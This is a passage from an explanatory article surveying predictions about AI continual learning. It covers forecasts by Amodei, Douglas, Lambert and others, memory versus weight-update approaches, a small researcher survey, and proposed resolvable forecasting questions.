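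Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shares some of Patel's caution but thinks RL could work much as human learning does. He thinks current models mainly need to get better at judging their own work and learning from few examples. He also thought that fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's podcast-editing problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Trajectory now sells something close to that. Greenblatt still expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can learn from as few examples as the best human learners do.

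### Two predictions from Anthropic

Dario Amodei made his best-known remark on the subject in a *Big Technology Podcast* interview released on 30 July 2025, though it is often dated to August. He said there is "maybe some evidence" that continual learning will be easier than people expect, as earlier obstacles were (transcript from The Singju Post, 2025). Transformer quotes him without the "maybe". He expected greater scale and a slightly different approach to solve the problem, much as reinforcement learning had solved reasoning.

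Amodei gave no deadline and did not say what a solution would look like, so his remark cannot be scored. Developers have not solved the problem with modest changes to present methods, which would support his remark, or found that they need a completely new kind of model, which would count against it.

He mainly argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. He thought ten million scientists of Nobel Prize calibre would make many breakthroughs in biology even if they could not learn anything new. He also said the only obstacle to building a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, was the engineering needed to run it. That obstacle has proved substantial, and GPT-6 Astra's window of about a million tokens holds less than 1% of that amount.

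Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in December 2025 that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a post that collects forecasts on the subject. *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), on the blog gu-log, traces the remark to the *No Priors* podcast.

If "satisfying" means a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights through everyday use without losing old abilities, no public product had met the prediction by December 2026. Google's sleep framework was still research. The Rio Times reported that the Illinois experiment, in which a model edited its own weights, was described in an unreviewed preprint and covered only one family of models. But Douglas did not say that the solution had to be public, and Anthropic might have one that it has not disclosed. He also said "probably",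 so his estimate could have been reasonable even if the prediction failed.

### Would notes and long context count?

Nathan Lambert expects developers to get much the same result as continuous training without changing a model's weights after release. In August 2025 he wrote that, with more context and computing power, language models would "of course" continually learn, though not like humans. He thought their use of context would "start to appear magical" within 18 months, or by February 2027, but there is no agreed way to test this.

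In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that saved instructions and context would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. He also argued that anyone who trains experience into one model's weights must repeat the work when a better model comes out, or stay a model behind. OpenAI's main releases are about eight weeks apart, so such an update would have less than two months to recover its cost. Keeping the training data makes retraining easier, but notes can move to the new model without any training.

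Some practical evidence supports this view. The policy writer Dean Ball reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects before starting a new one and applied lessons from problems he had met months earlier. But memory helps some models more than others. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up notes from the start of its input even when they are irrelevant, while Claude ignores irrelevant notes. The post predicts that memory and long context will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027.

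Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Lambert and Patel agree that language models do not learn as people do, and Patel's test does not mention weights. A model with frozen weights and excellent notes would pass if it came to understand his channel as well as a human editor does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly compares such systems to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

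But Lambert and Patel also disagree about what will happen. Lambert's view implies that a frozen model with enough context could pass Patel's test, whereas Patel expects text summaries to be "brittle" outside software engineering. The experiments described earlier give Patel some support. A file of procedures helped one model much less on long tasks than on short ones, and another model learned to follow rules better from weight updates than from examples in its prompt. But those models were far smaller than the ones Lambert has in mind.

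The choice of definition makes the most difference to the verdict on Douglas.

| Prediction | Due | If only weight updates count | If notes and memory also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Not met by any public general-purpose model | Open to argument |
| Mowshowitz: instructions and context are good enough | February 2027 at the latest | Does not apply | Open to argument |
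| *AI 2027*: Agent-2 trains daily without end | January 2027 | Not due, and no public sign of it | Does not apply |
| Kokotajlo: even odds of learning a job like a person | End of 2028 | Not due | Not due |
| Patel: even odds of the same | 2032 | Not due | Not due |

Developers could also combine the two approaches. The economist Samuel Hammond suggests that a model could use its context as short-term memory, then convert what it learned into a small change to its weights. The next session would start with an empty context and a slightly different model, which the developer could check against the old one. But he doubts there is much to gain while companies keep releasing better base models every few months.

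### A small survey and two testable questions

*Perspectives on continual learning* also reports a survey of AI safety researchers, nine of whom let the organisers present their answers. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates during deployment and learns new abilities efficiently from them without forgetting old ones. Seven people estimated the chance that such agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. One person gave 40% for widespread use but would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost, reliability or security.

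The organisers call the survey "fairly low-effort", and seven people are too few to represent expert opinion. The respondents may also have been forecasting different things. The definition was criticised in two comments for seeming to require weight updates, and one respondent thought it was too loose for a prediction. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest estimates were 70 percentage points apart.

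A better forecasting question would have a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer. For example, forecasters could ask whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI will confirm by the end of 2028 that it updated a public general-purpose model's weights at least weekly for three months, using data from people's use of that model. Release notes, regulatory filings or court records could settle the question. Changes to prompts, memory files or routers would not count. Based on the public evidence as of December 2026, the answer would be no. xAI has promised to improve Grok 4.20 every week, but it could do so without training on users' data. A "no" would mean only that no company had confirmed this kind of training, since a company could do it secretly.

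Forecasters could test Patel's milestone by asking whether, by the end of 2028, an independent evaluator will publish a trial in which AI systems and newly hired professionals do the same job for six months and the AI systems improve at least as much as the people. The evaluator would have to use the same starting model throughout, because switching to a better model partway through could look like learning. A fresh copy of that model, without the notes or training from the job, would also take the final test to show how much of the improvement came from experience. A pass by a system with frozen weights would support Lambert, but if only systems that updated their weights passed, that would support Patel's view that written notes are not enough.
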